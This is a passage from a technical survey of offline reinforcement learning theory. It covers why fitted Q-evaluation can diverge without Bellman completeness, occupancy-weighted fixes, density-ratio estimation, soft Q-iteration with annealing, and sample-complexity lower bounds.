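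More data would not help, since the rewards and transitions are deterministic. Limiting the size of the weights doesn't help much either. If the class contains only functions with values between −10 and 10, w stops growing at 5, and the estimates settle at 5 and 10 instead of zero.

With w = 1 and γ = 0.9, a round starts with estimates of 1 and 2 and a target of 1.8 in both states. Every function in the class is twice as large in the second state as in the first, so least squares gives 1.08 and 2.16, which is below the target in the first state and above it in the second. The next targets depend only on the second state's estimate, so the overestimate carries over to the next round and the underestimate that balanced it in the regression has no effect.

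Baird published a larger example of the same kind in 1995. It has seven states, a hub and six spokes. One action leads to the hub and the other to a random spoke. The policy under evaluation always chooses the hub, but the data contain both actions. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also describe a milder failure, found by Bertsekas in 1994, in which the weights converge but the fit is much worse than the best one in the class, as happens with the engine's constant class.

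LSTD, which solves for the weight directly, does better here. Its equation is Aw = b, with A = (5 − 6γ)/2 and b = 0. At γ = 0.9, A is −0.2 and the only solution is w = 0, which is correct. At γ = 5/6, A is zero and every weight solves the equation. The multiplier of FQE equals 1 − A/2.5, so in this example FQE diverges exactly when A is negative, while LSTD gives the correct weight whenever A is nonzero. LSTD's success at γ = 0.9 depends on realizability. If a change in the rewards moved the true values slightly outside the class, LSTD's total error would be 6.8 times that of the best fit.

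### What the inherent Bellman error detects

We can detect the problem in this example from the inherent Bellman error, but not from the distance between the true values and the class, which is zero. For a given w, the best fit misses the target by 0.8γw in the first state and by 0.4γw in the second, or 0.63γ|w| in the data-weighted norm. The table compares four classes for γ = 0.9, equal weights, and values between −10 and 10.

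| Class | Distance from the true values | Inherent Bellman error | Multiplier per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero function only | 0 | 0 | none needed |
| One feature, equal to 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| One feature, equal to 1 and 2 | 0 | 2.8 | 1.08 |
| Two features, all functions | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

Completeness is not monotone in the class. Adding the feature with values 1 and 2 to the class that contains only zero destroys completeness, and adding a second feature restores it. The best possible fit to the true values is the same for all four classes, so someone who adds features one at a time and checks only that fit would not be able to tell the classes apart.

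The inherent Bellman error does not change abruptly at γ = 5/6, where FQE switches from converging to diverging. At γ = 0.8, the error is still 2.5 for the class in the third row, but the multiplier is 0.96 and FQE converges to the truth.

### The norm mismatch

In *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, van der Laan and Kallus (2025) explain such counterexamples by a mismatch of norms. The Bellman operator is a contraction in the maximum norm, whereas the least-squares projection is nonexpansive in the data-weighted norm. A full round, which applies both, can therefore enlarge the error in either norm.

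In the example with w = 1 and γ = 0.9, this happens as follows.

| | Estimate | Bellman target | New fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm | 2.00 | 1.80 | 2.16 |
| Data-weighted norm | 1.58 | 1.80 | 1.71 |

The regression increases the maximum norm by more than the Bellman operator reduced it. In the data-weighted norm, the regression reduces the norm and the Bellman operator increases it, because the operator copies the value of the second state, which makes up only half of the data, to both states. Under completeness, the target already lies in the class, so the regression leaves it unchanged and the update remains a contraction in the maximum norm.

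This diagnosis has a long history. In 1997 Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning*, followed a suggestion by Sutton and attributed the known counterexamples to sampling states with frequencies unrelated to the dynamics of the system. They proved that a linear method converges if the states come from running the policy itself. In the two-state example, such data would soon consist almost entirely of the second state. If the second state has a share m of the regression weight, each round multiplies w by

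2γ(1+m)/(1+3m).

The multiplier falls from 2γ at m = 0 to γ at m = 1. It drops below 1 once m exceeds 2/3 for γ = 0.9, and once m exceeds 0.96 for γ = 0.99.

### Weighting by the policy's occupancy

The proportions of states and actions in a fixed batch can't be changed, but a weighted regression can count some records more than others. Van der Laan and Kallus propose weights that make the batch resemble the states and actions that the policy would visit. They leave the features, the targets and the rest of FQE unchanged.

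To define the weights, start from a random state in the data, follow π, and stop after each step with probability 1−β. The distribution of the visited state-action pairs is the discounted occupancy d_β. The occupancy discount β can differ from the γ in the value function. If ξ is the distribution of the first pair and dPπ is the distribution one step after d, then

d_β = (1−β)ξ + β d_βPπ.

The weight of a record is the density ratio ω(s,a) = d_β(s,a)/μ(s,a), where μ is the data distribution. In the two-state example, half of the runs start in the first state and leave it at once, so for β = 0.9 the first state makes up 5% of the occupancy. With equal amounts of data from both states, the weights are 0.1 for the first state and 1.9 for the second. The second state's share m is then 0.95, and at γ = 0.9 the multiplier falls from 1.08 to 0.91.

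To prove that this works for any policy and any transitions, let h be the difference between two functions, and let ‖·‖_d be the root mean square under d_β.

1. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so ‖Pπh‖²_d is at most the average of h² under d_βPπ.
2. By the equation for d_β, the distribution d_βPπ is nowhere larger than d_β/β. That average is therefore at most ‖h‖²_d/β.
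3. The operator Tπ multiplies the expected next value by γ, so it changes the distance between two functions by a factor of at most γ/√β.
4. Weighted least squares is a projection in the same norm, and therefore cannot increase the distance again.

One round of weighted FQE with unlimited data is thus a contraction with factor g = γ/√β, provided β > γ². Choosing β = γ always satisfies this and gives g = √γ, or 0.949 at γ = 0.9. Step 4 requires a convex class, which is one that contains the average of any two of its functions. Linear classes are convex, but classes of ordinary neural networks of fixed size are not.

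Because the whole round contracts, the iteration converges to a single function Q̄ in the class, and its error depends only on how well the class can fit Qπ. Q̄ is the projection of TπQ̄, and the best fit ΠQπ is the projection of TπQπ, since Tπ leaves Qπ unchanged. The two projections are at most g‖Q̄ − Qπ‖_d apart, and by the triangle inequality

‖Q̄ − Qπ‖_d ≤ 1/(1−g) · min ‖f − Qπ‖_d.

The bound no longer contains the inherent Bellman error. For a linear class, the Pythagorean argument used earlier for LSTD reduces the factor to 1/√(1−g²), which is 3.2 instead of 19.5 when β = γ = 0.9. If a change in rewards moves the true values outside the class in the two-state example, the actual factor is 1.6, compared with 6.8 for LSTD with equal weights, each measured in its own norm.

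A larger β improves the contraction but makes the weights more uneven. For the two-state example with γ = 0.9:

| Regression weights | Share of second state | Guaranteed g | Actual multiplier | Approximation factor, linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | none | 1.08 | none |
| β = 0.85 | 0.925 | 0.976 | 0.918 | 4.6 |
| β = 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.949 | 0.912 | 3.2 |
| β = 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.905 | 0.901 | 2.3 |

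As β approaches 1, the occupancy usually approaches the policy's stationary distribution, and the bound approaches the classical factor for on-policy data. Van der Laan and Kallus recommend β = γ as the default.

The guarantee covers the average error under the policy's occupancy, so the estimate may be poor in states the policy rarely visits. Because every run starts from a state in the data, each such state's frequency under the occupancy is at least 1−β times its frequency in the data. The error of the estimated state values, averaged over the states in the data, is therefore at most 1/√(1−β) times the guaranteed error, or 3.2 times for β = 0.9.

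If the runs start from the distribution of interest and β = γ, including a constant feature makes the estimated expected return from the start exactly right, even if the class cannot express Qπ. This is because least squares with a constant feature makes the one-step errors average to zero under the occupancy. In the engine example, the best policy started from low mileage has an occupancy of 69% low and 31% high mileage, with an average reward of 0.534. The constant fit is ten times that, or 5.34, which is the true value at low mileage. With equal weights the same class gave 2.5. The fit is still wrong at high mileage, where the true value is 4.31.

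### Earlier uses of reweighting

Several authors had stabilized off-policy methods by changing the distribution of the updates. Kolter (2011), in *The Fixed Points of Off-Policy TD*, showed that with arbitrary off-policy data the error of the temporal-difference solution can be unboundedly large, even when the class can represent the true value function well. Kolter proposed finding a convex set of data distributions with guarantees similar to the on-policy ones, then moving the observed distribution to the nearest member of that set. This does not require the policy's own occupancy, but each projection involves a semidefinite program, an optimization over matrices that takes a lot of computation in large problems.

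Around 2015, Sutton, Mahmood and White developed emphatic methods, which weight each update by a running count of how much earlier states lead to the current one. In the simplest emphatic methods, the average of these weights is proportional to the discounted occupancy with β = γ, so they would also give the second state in the two-state example 95% of the weight. In 2017, Hallak and Mannor instead used density ratios for the stationary distribution. These methods all make a small update after each observation, mostly with linear features. Van der Laan and Kallus apply the same principle to complete regressions with fixed targets, and their analysis allows nonlinear classes and estimated weights.

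### What estimated weights cost

The ratio ω exists only if the data contain every state and action that the policy visits, so no weighting can make up for a batch that lacks the second state. When the ratio exists, reweighting removes the instability, but it can increase the sample error because a few records may carry most of the weight. Suppose 1% of 200,000 records show the second state. For β = 0.9, each of these records has a weight of 90, and by the usual formula for weighted averages the batch is equivalent to only about 2,500 equally weighted records.

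The weights themselves are also unknown and come from an estimate. Let ε_ω be the root mean square relative error of the estimated ratios under the occupancy, W the largest ratio, b the inherent Bellman error, and ‖e‖ the distance from Qπ to its best fit, the last two also measured under the occupancy. For a linear class with d features, the bound of van der Laan and Kallus has the form

‖Q_K − Qπ‖_d ≤ g_ωᴷ‖Q₀ − Q̄‖_d + ‖e‖/(1−g) + C/(1−g_ω) · √(Wd/n) + C/(1−g_ω) · ε_ω · min{ b, ‖e‖/(1−g) },

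apart from logarithms. The four parts come from stopping after K rounds, approximation error, sample error, and errors in the weights. The contraction factor is now g_ω = g(1 + Cε_ω), which must stay below 1. The constant C is larger if the estimated weights are much too small in some feature direction. The theorem assumes independent records and a separate batch for estimating the weights. The K regressions can share one batch.

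The last part is a product because wrong weights matter only when the target lies outside the class. If the target lies inside, all positive weights give the same fit with unlimited data. Under Bellman completeness, b is zero and the weights drop out of this part, which is why ordinary FQE works in that case. With realizability alone, the targets may lie outside the class when the estimate is far from Qπ, but the gap closes as the estimate approaches Qπ, which is its own target. Errors in the weights then slow convergence but don't change its limit.

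Ordinary FQE corresponds to setting every weight to 1. In the two-state example with β = 0.9, this amounts to a relative error of 2.1, however large the batch is. If the ratio is estimated instead, its error can shrink as the batch grows.

If every weight is within a fraction ε of the true ratio, the iteration remains a contraction as long as g√((1+ε)/(1−ε)) is below 1. With β = γ, this allows errors of 5% at γ = 0.9 but only 0.5% at γ = 0.99. This condition is sufficient but can be much stricter than necessary. The two-state example converges whenever the second state has more than two thirds of the weight, so the ratio of the second state's weight to the first's can fall from 19:1 to just above 2:1 and the iteration still converges.

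In more flexible classes, the part of the target outside the class may be small on average but large in a narrow region, where errors in the weights matter more. The general theorem therefore assumes that the maximum size of this part is at most a constant times its average size raised to a power h. Linear classes have h = 1 under mild conditions, and functions of q variables with smoothness s have h = 2s/(2s+q). If Qπ is in the class and h is below 1, errors in the weights contribute a term of order ε_ω^(1/(1−h)). For s = 2 and q = 4, this is the square of the weight error, so a relative error of 10% adds about 1%, ignoring constants.

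### Fitting the density ratios

Many methods estimate ω by finding weights that satisfy the balance equation for d_β when averaged against a set of test functions. The test functions must be rich enough to reveal wrong weights, so these methods need an assumption about the test functions that is much like completeness. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) proposed a procedure called FORE that avoids this assumption.

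FORE resembles FQE but carries a distribution forward in time instead of carrying values backward.

1. Start with a weight of 1 for every record.
2. Reweight the data, move one step ahead under π, and mix in a share 1−β of starting pairs.
3. Fit the ratio between the resulting distribution and the data distribution.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new weights.

Step 3 requires only averages over the records, the starting pairs and the next pairs, not the densities themselves. For the engine's best policy with β = 0.9, a low-mileage start and equally frequent states in the data, the exact version of this procedure gives low mileage successive shares of 50%, 78%, 65% and 71%, converging to 69%. In the two-state example it reaches the correct weights of 0.1 and 1.9 after one round.

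The fit uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another by the average logarithm of their ratio. Moving two distributions one step ahead cannot increase this divergence, and mixing in the same starting pairs shrinks it by the factor β. The projection in step 3 uses the same divergence, so the mismatch in FQE does not arise. The class of ratios only has to contain the true ω, not the intermediate ratios, so enlarging the class can never break this condition.

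The error of the fitted ratio again consists of the error from stopping after finitely many iterations, an approximation error and a sample error. Combining this result with weighted FQE gives a guarantee with two function classes, one for values and one for ratios. If each class contains its true function and the data cover the policy, only the sample and iteration errors remain. Completeness is replaced by the assumption that the ratio class contains the true ratio. This is still a substantial assumption, because the ratio depends on the policy, the transitions and how the data were collected, and features that describe values well may not describe ratios well.

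The full guarantee also requires the ratio to be positive wherever there are data. For batches with gaps, van der Laan and Kallus offer a version that stops counting a run at its first uncovered state-action pair. If rewards are never negative, the population version of this estimate is a lower bound on the policy's value, and the share of the occupancy that remains measures how much of the policy the data cover.

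One can also use an estimated ratio to correct the estimated return directly, by adding the average of the one-step errors weighted by that ratio. The bias of the corrected estimate is at most a constant times the product of the ratio error and the value error, so it is zero if either error is zero. At γ = 0.9, the bound for the corrected return is 19.5ε_ω times the value error under the occupancy, where ε_ω is the relative error of the ratios. The bound for the uncorrected return is 3.2 times the same value error, so the correction improves the guarantee only if ε_ω is below about 16%.

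### From evaluation to control

When the goal is to find a good policy, the greedy policy and its occupancy change with every estimate. The natural weights would be the occupancy of the best policy, but that is unknown. Realizability also guarantees less here than in evaluation. Mehta and Meyn constructed examples in 2026 in which the function class contains the true function but the iteration has more than one possible limit.

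The extension by van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Soft Fitted Q-Iteration without Bellman Completeness*, starts by smoothing the maximum in the Bellman operator. It replaces maxₐ Q(s,a) by

u · log Σₐ π₀(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/u),

where π₀ is a fixed reference policy and u > 0 is called the temperature. The corresponding soft policy chooses each action with probability proportional to π₀(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/u). Consider a high-mileage engine, where replacing is worth 4.31 and keeping 4.08, and let π₀ choose each action half of the time. At u = 0.1, the soft policy replaces the engine with probability 0.91 and the smoothed maximum is 4.25. At u = 1, the probability is 0.56 and the smoothed maximum 4.20, close to the plain average.

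Smoothing makes the Bellman operator differentiable. At the soft-optimal function Q*ᵤ, its derivative is γ times the expected next value under the soft-optimal policy. Near Q*ᵤ, soft control therefore behaves like evaluating a fixed policy, and the proof for weighted FQE applies up to a remainder. If the weights come from the occupancy of a policy close enough to the optimal one, each round contracts the error by a factor near √γ.

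The guarantee is local because the remainder grows with the distance from Q*ᵤ divided by the temperature. The iteration has to start within a radius of

(u · log(1/γ)/(4C))^(1/h)

of the solution, where h now describes how well the average difference between two functions in the class controls the largest difference. For linear classes h can be arbitrarily close to 1, so the radius shrinks roughly in proportion to the temperature. It also shrinks with the horizon. Going from γ = 0.9 to 0.99 makes it about 33 times smaller for h near 1, since C grows as well.

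Temperature annealing removes the need for a good starting point. At a high enough temperature, the soft policy hardly depends on Q, and the iteration approaches the solution from any starting point in the class. The procedure then lowers the temperature in stages.

1. At the current temperature, compute the soft policy of the latest estimate and fit its occupancy ratio.
2. Run K weighted regressions with these weights held fixed.
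3. Lower the temperature by a constant factor and repeat, starting from the last estimate.

The solution moves by at most γL/(1−γ) times the change in temperature, where L is log|A| for a uniform reference policy. For the engine this multiplier is 6.2, so cooling from 0.2 to 0.1 moves the solution by at most 0.62. If the temperature steps are small enough, each estimate lies within the radius for the next temperature. With unlimited data, exact convergence requires the class to contain Q*ᵤ only at the final temperature. At earlier temperatures, a small misfit is harmless as long as the estimates stay within the radius.

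Annealing the temperature to zero would shrink the radius to zero, so van der Laan and Kallus switch to ordinary FQI at a small positive temperature and refit the weights after every round. This last phase requires Q* to be in the class and near-ties between actions to be rare under the best policy. The engine's smallest margin is 0.23, and switching at a temperature of 0.018 keeps the difference between the soft and ordinary solutions below half of that margin.

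With finite data, the error at the final temperature has the same sources as in weighted FQE. If the class contains the solution, the regression error is multiplied by about 1/(1−γ), and the weight error enters as a higher power with a stronger dependence on the horizon. The proof uses new records for every regression. With four temperatures and 50 rounds at each, 200,000 records would leave 1,000 per regression, before any are set aside for the ratios. Reusing one batch is possible in practice, but the theorem does not cover it. The starting temperature and the cooling steps also depend on constants of the problem that a user would rarely know, so the theorem guarantees that a successful schedule exists but does not provide a practical way to choose one.

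## Lower bounds on the number of samples

In the two-state example, FQE diverges, but LSTD finds the correct weight from the same data. The example therefore shows that FQE can fail, but leaves open whether a better algorithm exists. A lower bound on the number of samples shows that no algorithm can succeed with fewer. Its proof constructs two or more decision problems that need different answers but produce nearly the same data, so any algorithm gives a bad answer to at least one of them.

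Many of these proofs reduce the problem to something like detecting a biased coin. Any method needs on the order of 1/p² tosses to tell a fair coin from one whose chance of heads is off by p. Ordinary regression has the same inverse-square dependence on the error. If the target lies in a linear class and the data cover the features well, the sample error is of order √(d/n), so an error of ε takes about d/ε² samples. This number is polynomial, meaning it is bounded by fixed powers of d, 1/ε and the horizon 1/(1−γ). If one of the assumptions behind the √(d/n) rate fails, the number can become exponential in d or in the horizon, or grow with the number of states.

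### A tree that no data distribution covers

Leaving important states out of the data can easily make learning impossible. Chen and Jiang rule out this trivial failure by letting the learner choose the data distribution.

The lower bound uses problems that are trees of depth H, where H is 1/(1−γ) rounded down. Each action leads deterministically to a different branch, and only the leaves give a reward. The reward is 1 with probability 1/2 + ε at one leaf and with probability 1/2 at every other leaf. An algorithm can find the better leaf only by testing leaves, which takes on the order of |A|ᴴ/ε² samples for |A| actions. With two actions, the tree has 1,024 leaves for γ = 0.9 and about 10³⁰ for γ = 0.99.

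The function class does not explain the large number of samples required. The learner receives one class that contains Q* for every possible tree and a second that contains all the Bellman images, which is a form of completeness. Bounds for finite classes replace d with the logarithm of the number of functions. For the first class, this logarithm is H ln|A|, which is only 69 for the deeper tree.

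The construction lacks coverage. For every leaf there is a policy that reaches it with certainty, but any data distribution assigns some leaf probability at most |A|^(−H). The concentrability coefficient is therefore at least |A|^H for every data distribution, so assuming a small coefficient restricts the decision problem as well as the data. Exploration would not help, because a learner that collects its own data still has to test the leaves.

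### Linear values and the amplification of small errors

Ordinary linear regression only needs data that cover every feature direction. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) proves that such coverage is not enough to evaluate a policy, even if the values of every policy are linear in the features. The paper considers undiscounted problems that last H steps, with feature vectors of length at most 1. Even when the data cover all d directions equally, which is the best possible coverage in this sense, any algorithm needs on the order of (d/2)ᴴ samples.

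Each of the H levels has m = d/2 ordinary states and one special state. Action 1 leads from any state to the special state of the next level, and action 2 leads from each ordinary state to its counterpart in the next level. Within a level, each pair of an ordinary state and an action has its own feature. The special state's feature vector is the sum of the m features for action 1, divided by √m to give it length 1. The data contain all ordinary states and both actions equally often, but no special states.

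A tiny reward in the last level then grows as follows.

1. In the last level, every ordinary state pays 1 or −1, with mean r₀. The data show these payments.
2. By linearity, the special state of that level is worth m·r₀/√m, or √m·r₀.
3. One level earlier, action 1 leads from every ordinary state to that special state, so it is worth √m·r₀ too. By linearity again, the special state of this earlier level is worth m·r₀.
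4. Each further level multiplies the value by another √m, so the special state in the first level is worth m^(H/2)·r₀.

The special states give rewards that make these values correct, but the data never include those rewards. With d = 20 and H = 6, a mean reward of 0.001 in the last level produces a value of 1 at the start, while a mean reward of 0 produces a value of 0. To tell the two cases apart, an algorithm has to detect a mean of 0.001 among rewards of 1 and −1, which takes on the order of a million records for H = 6 and 10¹² for H = 12.

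Because the features express the true values exactly, none of this error is approximation error. Wang and colleagues note that repeated least squares is unbiased in this setting, but that its variance grows exponentially with the horizon H. When H = 1, the same assumptions give the usual squared error of order d/n.

The missing assumption is completeness. Suppose the current estimate assigns the value v to the special state of the next level. The Bellman target is then v for action 1 in every ordinary state, and v plus a fixed reward in the special state. In any linear function, the second value is √m times the first, so the target is linear only if v is the true value. If v is wrong, the misfit does not show up in the regression because the data contain no special states. Under completeness, a polynomial number of samples is enough if the data cover the features well.

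The result extends from evaluating a policy to finding a good one. If the first action is a choice between a certain reward of 0.5 and the hard problem, the learner has to know whether the hard problem is worth 0 or 1 to choose well. If only the optimal action values are linear, the learner can need a number of samples exponential in d, even with a simulator. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (2020) proves this bound, as Wang, Wang and Kakade point out in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*.

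### Infinite horizons

With an infinite horizon, even unlimited data with good feature coverage may not determine the answer. *A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting* (Amortila, Jiang and Xie, 2020) gives the earlier example of a log that contains only the first of two states. The data cover the single feature well but do not include the second state's reward, which determines both states' values. In a version with two actions, each action leads to a different unseen state, so the learner cannot tell which action is better.

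A single record from each missing state would solve these small problems. Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, asks whether a good batch always exists. In this setting, an oracle selects the state-action pairs, knowing the family of possible problems but not which one is real. The learner receives the exact reward and transition probabilities for each selected pair, so the data contain no noise.

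To see why this can still fail, consider the Bellman equation for a linear value function:

(φ(s,a) − γφ(s′,a′))·θ = r.

The data determine the weights θ only in directions covered by the difference φ(s,a) − γφ(s′,a′). If γφ(s′,a′) cancels φ(s,a) in some direction in every sampled transition, the data contain no information about the weight in that direction, and the matrix A in LSTD is singular. Data that cover the features, as regression requires, may therefore not be enough for policy evaluation.

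Zanette's construction for finding a good policy uses a hidden vector w of length 1. A safe action gives reward 1/2 and ends the process. Every other action is a vector x of length at most 1 with no negative entries. It leads to a middle state with probability x·w/γ, capped at 1, and otherwise ends the process. The same vector actions are available in the middle state. In one version of the problem, all vector actions give zero reward. In the other, they give reward x·w − γ when this is positive and zero otherwise, so repeating the action w has value 1. The two versions differ only for actions that point almost exactly along w. For γ = 0.99, an action of length 1 must be within about 8 degrees of w to give different rewards in the two versions.

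Since nobody knows w in advance, the batch has to include an action close to every possible w. The number of actions needed grows exponentially with the dimension d. For d = 20, the lower bound is 34 actions at γ = 0.9 and at least 76 billion at γ = 0.99.

A learner that can collect data step by step needs only d + 1 policies. It first tries d actions, works out w from how often each one leads to the middle state, and then tries w. The transitions in a fixed batch can also reveal w, but the learner can't then collect more data by trying it.

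This difficulty does not arise when the number of steps is fixed at H. With exact rewards and transitions, dH well-chosen queries are enough, because the learner can work backward from the last step. This result does not carry over to a discount with 1/(1−γ) = H, although results for either setting usually carry over to the other with minor changes. Amortila, Jiang and Xie left open whether the difference is fundamental.

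### A log that covers every reachable state

The ordinary concentrability coefficient is infinite in the example with special states, because policies reach states that the data lack. In 2019 Chen and Jiang asked whether a small coefficient would make realizability sufficient. They conjectured that it would not, but they also showed that two standard kinds of proof could not settle the matter:

- A family with exponentially many possible models is too small. From a list of candidate models, a learner can compute every Q* and every Bellman image, so it gets completeness for free. The number of records it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of models.
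- A family with few states is too simple. If the data cover all state-action pairs about equally, a learner can merge states to which every function in the class assigns the same values, and then solve the resulting table.

A proof therefore needed a family with many states and an enormous number of models, but few value functions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) found such a family and proved the conjecture.

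In their construction, action 1 leads from the start to a state with a known reward. Action 2 leads to a random state in a hidden subset of the intermediate states, and no policy can reach the other intermediate states. States in the subset lead to X, which gives a reward of 1 per step forever, or to Y, which gives no reward. The other intermediate states lead to Z or Y. The family contains two kinds of problems.

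| | Kind 1 | Kind 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states in the subset | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of X from a state in the subset | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of Z from any other intermediate state | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward at Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Better first action | 1 | 2 |

The data contain all intermediate states equally often. In both kinds of problem, one eighth of the records from these states lead to X, three eighths to Z and one half to Y. The reward at Z would distinguish the two kinds, but the data contain no records from Z. Coverage is still good without them because no policy can reach Z. The concentrability coefficient is at most 16.

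The learner could find the answer if the same intermediate state appeared in several records. A state that has led to X once must be in the subset, so the next record from it is evidence of whether X follows with probability 1/4 or 1/2. But with enough states, almost none appears twice. Foster and colleagues prove that for S states, no algorithm succeeds with fewer than on the order of S^(1/3) records. With their constants, the bound rules out success with 1,000 records only if there are at least about 8 trillion states, but there may easily be that many when states are camera images.

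All intermediate states have the same value, wherever the subset lies, so two functions are enough to represent the values of every policy in every problem of the family. Using them as features gives a linear class with d = 2. Ordinary regression with two features would have a sample error of order √(2/n), but here no fixed number of records is enough for every S. The class again lacks completeness, because the Bellman image of a value function from kind 1 in a problem of kind 2 is three times as high inside the subset as outside it. A complete class would need a separate function for every possible subset.

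The unreachable states cause the problem. If the log contained only reachable states, a few dozen records would be enough to estimate how often X follows. Foster and colleagues call this problem over-coverage. Extra data can make a problem harder when the learner cannot tell which records are relevant. They also prove a version of the lower bound in which all the data come from the first two steps of running policies. In that version, the number of samples must grow with the number of states, or exponentially with the concentrability coefficient or the horizon.

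### Stronger coverage instead of completeness

Xie and Jiang had already shown in 2021 that realizability is enough under a stronger coverage condition, which requires the one-step concentrability coefficient to be small. This coefficient also depends on transitions from unreachable states. The construction of Foster and colleagues violates this condition because such transitions lead to Z, which is not in the data.

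Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adapt the method to policy evaluation. It works like a tournament:

1. Take two candidate functions from the class.
2. Merge all states to which both functions assign the same values. This turns the problem into a table.
3. Estimate from the data how far the first candidate is from satisfying the Bellman equation in this table.
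4. Repeat this for all pairs and choose the candidate whose worst result is smallest.

If one of the two candidates is the true function, the table can express it exactly. Fitting a table is a form of averaging, so it avoids the instability of linear regression. However, the earlier grid for 20 linear features contains about 10⁸⁶ functions, which is far too many to compare every pair. The guaranteed error in the adapted version also falls only as n^(−1/4).

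### Whole trajectories

Foster and colleagues left open whether complete trajectories would help. Jia and colleagues show that, for policy evaluation, complete trajectories do not help in general. In their problems, the number of trajectories has to grow exponentially with H, even though the concentrability coefficient is of order H⁵ and the function class has only two functions, including the true one.

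The difficulty comes from merging states. Suppose each step has three states, and the policy under evaluation moves from state 1 to state 2, then to state 3, where it stays. If both functions in the class assign the same values to states 1 and 2, and the batch is too small for states to repeat, the learner has to treat these two states as one group. State 1 is much more common than state 2 in the data, so the policy seems to stay in the group at nearly every step. With 20 steps, the merged model gives the policy a probability of at least 2.6% of being in the group at the last step, although it actually left long before. Only about one in a million samples from that step falls in the group, so to evaluate the policy, the learner would have to know rewards that it almost never observes.

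A complete trajectory could expose the mistake by showing two consecutive steps. The construction prevents this by inserting extra steps. At each one, the logging policy replaces the current state with a fresh random draw with probability 1/2. After 20 extra steps, the chance that no replacement has occurred is about one in a million, so the trajectory contains hardly more information than separate records. The policy under evaluation never chooses the replacement, so its value does not change.

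Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári proved in 2024 that a polynomial number of trajectories is enough to learn a good policy under a stronger assumption about the features, namely that the values of every policy are linear in them, if the concentrability coefficient is also small. Their proof skips states where the choice of action hardly matters, which turns the problem into one that is close to a linear MDP. Trajectories, unlike separate records, show where the process goes after the skipped states. The result does not conflict with that of Jia and colleagues, who assume only that the class contains the value function of one policy. It remained open whether an efficient algorithm could learn a good policy from that many trajectories.

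### Data that cover only the best policy

Few datasets cover everything that any policy might do, so many practical methods are designed for a weaker condition, called partial coverage, in which the data only have to cover the best policy. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) proves that partial coverage is not enough, even if the function class contains Q* and is Bellman complete.

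In their example, one of two first actions has a mean reward of 1/2 and the other has a slightly higher mean, 1/2 + Δ. The better action leads, through a large group of intermediate states, to a state where the logged action gives a reward of 1. The other leads through a different group to a state where the logged action gives a reward of 0, and two unlogged actions would give rewards of 1 and −2. Under optimal play, both routes are therefore worth 1 after the first step, so the Q* values of the first actions differ by only Δ.

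A learner that does not know which unlogged action is safe should keep to the logged one, and then a wrong first action loses slightly more than 1 in value. Choosing the first action at random loses about half of that on average. To avoid this loss, the learner has to detect the difference Δ, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² records, or collect enough records for intermediate states to repeat, which takes on the order of √S. For Δ = 0.001 and a very large S, it needs about a million records. In ordinary problems, confusing two actions whose values differ by 0.001 loses only 0.001. A similar bound holds for complete trajectories.

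Completeness keeps the estimation error small here, but the learner still has to choose a policy without knowing which of the remaining value functions is true. Suppose two remain. Action x is worth 1 under the first and 0 under the second, action y is the reverse, and action z is worth 0.99 under both. A method that picks one function and follows it may lose 1, while choosing z loses at most 0.01. Liu and colleagues propose an algorithm that looks for such safe choices.

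Under completeness and partial coverage, a polynomial number of samples is enough if any one of three further conditions holds. The first is that the best action beats the second best by a minimum margin in every state. The second, for continuous actions, is that the value falls fast enough as the action moves away from the best one. The third is that the objective includes a penalty for departing from a reference policy. In this third case the number of samples grows as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁴ in earlier work, but the guarantee is for a slightly different goal because the penalty changes which policy is best.

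The table lists the main cases. "Coverage" means a small concentrability coefficient for all policies, unless the row specifies something else.

| Function class | Data | Samples needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman complete | Separate records with coverage | Polynomial |
| Bellman complete | Best distribution, unrestricted dynamics | Exponential in the horizon |
| Values of all policies linear | All feature directions | Exponential in the horizon, or no number is enough |
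| Values of all policies linear | Separate records with coverage | Grows with the number of states |
| Contains the true function | Small one-step coefficient | Polynomial |
| Contains the true function | Trajectories with coverage, for evaluation | Exponential in the horizon |
| Values of all policies linear | Trajectories with coverage | Polynomial |
| Contains Q*, Bellman complete | Coverage of the best policy only | Grows with the number of states or 1/Δ² |
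| Same, with a minimum margin between actions | Coverage of the best policy only | Polynomial |

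## Lower bounds on the cost of misspecified features

Many of the lower bounds above concern features that express the true values exactly, so the difficulty comes from the data. When the features are slightly wrong, the bounds for FVI multiply the approximation error by a factor that can reach the hundreds. Some of that factor could come from a loose proof or a poor algorithm. LSTD is close to the best possible method for evaluating a fixed policy on most kinds of data. When the goal is to find a good policy, the horizon, the number of features and the coverage of the data each contribute to the factor, and researchers have mostly studied them separately.

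### The horizon

If every regression has error at most ε at every state, then after many iterations the greedy policy's value is at most 2γε/(1−γ)² below optimal. Scherrer and Lesner (2012) prove in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* that the gap can be this large for value iteration with such errors. Their example has states 1, 2, 3 and so on. State 1 gives zero reward and leads back to itself. From any higher state i, moving down to i−1 gives zero reward, while staying gives a reward of −2ε(γ−γⁱ)/(1−γ). The optimal policy always moves down, so V* is zero everywhere.

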